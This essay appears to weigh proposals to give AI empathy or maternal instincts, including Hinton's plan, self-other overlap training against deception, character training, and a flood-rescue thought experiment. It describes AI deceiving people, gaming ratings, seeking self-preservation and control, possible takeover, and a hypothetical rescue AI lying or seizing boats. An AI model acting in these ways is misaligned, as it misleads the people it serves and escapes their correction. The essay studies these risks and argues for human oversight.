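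### Hinton's mother and baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI maternal instincts. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. According to Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, he thinks technology companies are wrong to try to keep such systems submissive, because an AI could one day manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He chose this model because the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as also quoted in Rogelberg (2025), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue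 AI models with 'maternal instincts'*.

He has kept making the case. In September 2026 he said that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Magdaleno (2026) reports in *KI als Mutter* that a month later, at a science festival in Tenerife, he again proposed modelling AI on a protective mother instead of an obedient assistant. He told The Telegraph there that "we're toast" if we don't make AIs that really care about us.

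Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build an AI with maternal instincts. He also speaks less confidently than he once did about whether those instincts would last. In a December 2025 interview described on the business site TMTPost (Zhao, 2025), he said that an AI with deep maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't switch off theirs for an easier life, because they know their child would suffer. By October 2026 he was asking whether developers could make a protective drive that would survive such rewriting, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

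The comparison with mothers is partly persuasive, since an AI that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But an AI that wants something harmful has the same kind of reason to keep wanting it. This makes it more important to get an AI's concerns right the first time, but the argument doesn't help with that. It also covers only changes that the AI makes on purpose, whereas a mother can become colder through exhaustion or illness without choosing to.

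Hinton also uses the word "control" loosely. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and who may hold it. Citizens who controlled a government only in that way could make it notice their distress but couldn't vote it out. Most children grow up and make their own decisions, but people might never do so under a far more intelligent AI.

### Replies to Hinton

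Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, makes a similar complaint. She told Egan that Hinton's plan was "the wrong way to frame it" and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. She wants AI that preserves human agency. Her objection would apply even if the plan worked perfectly, because it concerns what people would lose under a loving AI. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather develop a collaborative relationship between humans and AI than instil human values in it.

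The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts the plan could work. He argues that maternal care in humans depends on emotions, which depend on biochemistry that AI lacks. A columnist for TechCentral.ie agrees and suspects that people talk about mothers because they lack a satisfying engineering solution to the problem of control.

Thagard may be right that a machine cannot *feel* what a mother feels. But hormones also affect what a mother does. Among other things, they make her alert to her baby's cries and keep the baby's needs high among her priorities. Something other than hormones could have these effects in a machine, and Hinton's proposal mostly requires the effects.

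In Psychology Today's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, Carlos Montemayor and a co-author agree with Thagard but don't think the chemistry is the whole problem. They argue that simulated emotion often serves some further purpose, whereas a mother's care is unconditional. They also think real care depends on two beings who can feel something for each other. They say an attentive AI is easier to imagine than a maternal one.

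Their point about strategy is the more serious of the two. If an AI is kind because kindness earns it good ratings, it may stop when nobody is rating it, as Byrnes also fears. But this doesn't show that a machine's concern must be strategic, since an AI could treat people's welfare as a goal in itself. It would be hard to find out whether it did, because both kinds of AI would behave well while people were watching.

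### Training a model to treat others like itself

One technical proposal borrows from research on empathy. When people watch someone else in pain, some of the brain regions that respond to their own pain become active. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes an attempt to produce a similar overlap in AI models. The researchers give a model pairs of closely matched texts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, then adjust the model to shrink the difference between its activations on the two. They hope that a model that handles other people's situations much as it handles its own will be less inclined to deceive them, since it has no reason to deceive itself.

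In the main test, a would-be burglar asks the model which of two rooms to go to, and one of them contains something expensive. The model deceives him if it sends him to the other room. The paper's workshop version reports that the training cut deceptive answers from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent in Mistral 7B, a small language model. An expanded set of tests added two larger models:

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
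|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The training did little or no harm to the models' general abilities. It also reduced deception in simple simulated agents that learned by reward. These are large effects for such a simple method. But Mistral's rate of deception before training differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two sets of tests, so the results seem to depend a lot on how the tests were set up.

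The burglar's question is also an odd test of empathy, because the model passes by telling a thief where the valuables are, and many caring people would lie to him. The test shows that the training makes models more honest in this situation, but not that it makes them more compassionate. The burglar example also illustrates a danger for government, since a tax official who treated every taxpayer's wishes as her own would be honest with them but collect very little tax.

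### Training for good character

Other researchers try to teach a model good conduct and the reasons for it, without reference to the brain. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes experiments on older versions of Claude. After they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put the model in fictional dilemmas of its own. They also improved models' behavior by training them on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

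Training on examples that closely resembled the test was less useful. It raised scores on that test but didn't improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Perhaps a model learns from such examples what to do in one sort of situation, but has to learn what makes an act right or wrong to give good advice. This explanation resembles Jeanette Kennett's idea that concern for reasons can make people moral even if they are slow to read others' feelings.

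Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is a serious problem for giving an AI power. Good character would matter most when the AI finds that no court or government can stop it, and nobody can properly rehearse that moment the way a developer can rehearse thousands of benefits claims before an AI decides a real one.

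### Why copying human empathy could backfire

Even a method that reliably gave an AI human empathy would also give it the faults of human empathy. People who feel for one sick child may move her ahead of children in greater need, and some AI models already favour an identified victim over a statistical one. Gonier and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the problem. They imagine an AI that tries to prevent human extinction by releasing a virus that sterilises half the people who catch it. They suggest that most people would be horrified because they would think of how it would affect themselves, their loved ones and their society, "likely in that order". Putting oneself and one's loved ones first might prevent the virus from being released, but it would be a terrible way to allocate hospital beds.

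Maternal love is one of the most partial human feelings. We admire a mother who would give up anything for her daughter, but if she worked in a school's admissions office, we would expect her to leave the room when her daughter's application came up. An AI that loved people as a mother does would need to love billions of them equally, which no mother has ever done. If it became attached to the people it talked to most, those with the time and confidence to talk to it would gain an advantage over everyone else.

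An AI that shared people's feelings would also be easier to manipulate. Anyone who wanted something from it could learn which stories moved it, and a company could produce ten thousand of them in an afternoon. Anthropic's experiments with Claude's "loving" vector suggest that stronger warmth can make a model less likely to tell people unwelcome truths.

If the AI really felt something, it might also suffer. An official who turns down desperate people all day can go home, talk to friends and eventually find another job. It would be cruel to build a mind that felt every refusal and then have it make a million a week. Developers might dull its distress to make it work well, but that would remove the feeling they had built it to have.

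### How human-like does a safe AI need to be?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes human-like motives from safe ones. Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, examines an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect current methods to produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. Such an AI would most want a world that people consider worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so they conclude that we should expect it to.

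Carlsmith doubts that the drives would be so strange. Evolution favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't aim at it. AI models learn from human writing, so they already have concepts such as goodness that training could turn into motives. He also denies that disaster follows logically from strange motives.

A guide dog can behave safely even though its reasons for working are not much like a person's. It doesn't know why its owner wants to get to the bank, but trainers teach it to disobey an order to walk in front of a car. The owner depends on that refusal, not on the dog's mind resembling his own. An AI with peculiar tastes could be safe in the same way if it always refused to deceive people or seize power. Human-like feeling doesn't guarantee good conduct, as Major Trapp showed at Józefów when he wept but still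 ordered the massacre.

The comparison works because trainers can test the dog on streets like those where it will work, and can retire it if it fails. An AI in complete control would face choices on which nobody had tested it, and where no rule applied, it could decide according to its own peculiar tastes. The more power an AI has, and the less anyone can correct it, the more it matters that its goals roughly match people's. Having such goals may or may not involve feelings like ours.

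### Three designs for a disaster-relief AI

Suppose an AI allocates rescue boats after a flood, and one boat can make one more trip before dark. Elena sends it a video of her son Tomás, who is eight and diabetic. The flood has swept away his insulin, and he looks into the camera and asks whether he is going to die. He has a 10 per cent chance of dying if he waits until morning. Nobody has heard from a care home across town, because its phones are down. The health register lists three residents there who depend on oxygen machines. The batteries will run out at midnight, and each of the three then has a 50 per cent chance of dying. A trip to Tomás would save 0.1 lives on average, and a trip to the care home would save 1.5. The figures are invented.

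The AI's designers might have built it to share people's feelings, to care equally about everyone, or to follow rules without concern for anyone. In the last case, suppose the rules require it to rank requests by medical urgency.

| Design | Where the boat goes | How people could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | To Tomás, whose fear it shares | By making a more moving video |
| Impartial compassion | To the care home | By inventing facts about who is in danger |
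| Rules without concern | To Tomás, who made the only request | By learning which words count as urgent |

The unfeeling AI makes the same mistake as the empathetic one, because its rules count only people who ask for help. Its designers could add a rule telling it to check the health register whenever the phones fail. It would then do as well as the compassionate AI, and inspectors could predict its decisions more easily. But somebody has to think of that rule before the flood. Even without the rule, an AI that wanted everyone to survive would have a reason to wonder why nobody in a whole neighbourhood had asked for help.

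The compassionate AI shouldn't ignore the video. If Elena mentions that the pharmacy is under water, the AI can infer that other diabetics in the town may be in trouble too. It can also tell her that no boat is coming tonight, explain how to look after Tomás until morning, and send a boat at dawn. It treats her appeal as information about what people need, whereas the empathetic AI is moved by how well she pleads.

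Byrnes's worry also applies to this design. If the AI treated the number of lives saved as a score to maximise, it might falsely tell Elena that a boat was on its way so that she would stop calling, or take fishermen's boats by force. An impartially compassionate AI therefore needs some fixed rules, such as a ban on lying and on taking property without legal authority. Following those rules would occasionally lead to deaths, but people could not safely rely on an AI that broke them whenever it calculated that doing so would save more lives.

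### The impartial spectator as a model

Adam Smith's impartial spectator is a good model for the compassionate design. Smith also used a disaster to explain why we need such a spectator. He imagined that an earthquake had swallowed the whole of China. A humane man in Europe would say some sad things about it and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the same man would be horrified at letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith thought this was because the man sees himself as an impartial spectator would, as one person among many and no more important than the rest. He didn't think "that feeble spark of benevolence" could explain it.

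An AI that followed this model would consider the night from Elena's position and from that of each resident on oxygen, then work out which decision someone with no connection to any of them could approve. This would work even if nobody from the care home appeared in a video. Smith's spectator sympathises with people, so a machine without feeling could only approximate him. It could identify what each person feared and give each fear its proper weight, but it wouldn't share those fears.

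Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes a more modest role for AI, which is to advise people who know they are biased and who remain responsible for the decision. Such an AI could learn from far more societies and situations than any one person encounters. But he warns that an AI that learned only from our own society would repeat and strengthen its prejudices. He also thinks an AI would have to understand emotions as well as follow moral rules, because the impartial spectator is supposed to free us from the limits of any particular set of rules. He doubted that the machine learning models of the time could do this. Today's language models understand written descriptions of emotion much better, but they still have biases about whose life counts for more.

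Tomczak also argues that when our judgement and the AI's disagree, we may have no independent way to tell which is better justified, and that better training may not remove this difficulty. He therefore insists that people must be able to question such a system and challenge its answers. Elena should be able to ask why the boat is going to the care home. If she knows that the home closed last year and that the register is out of date, somebody needs to be able to turn the boat round.
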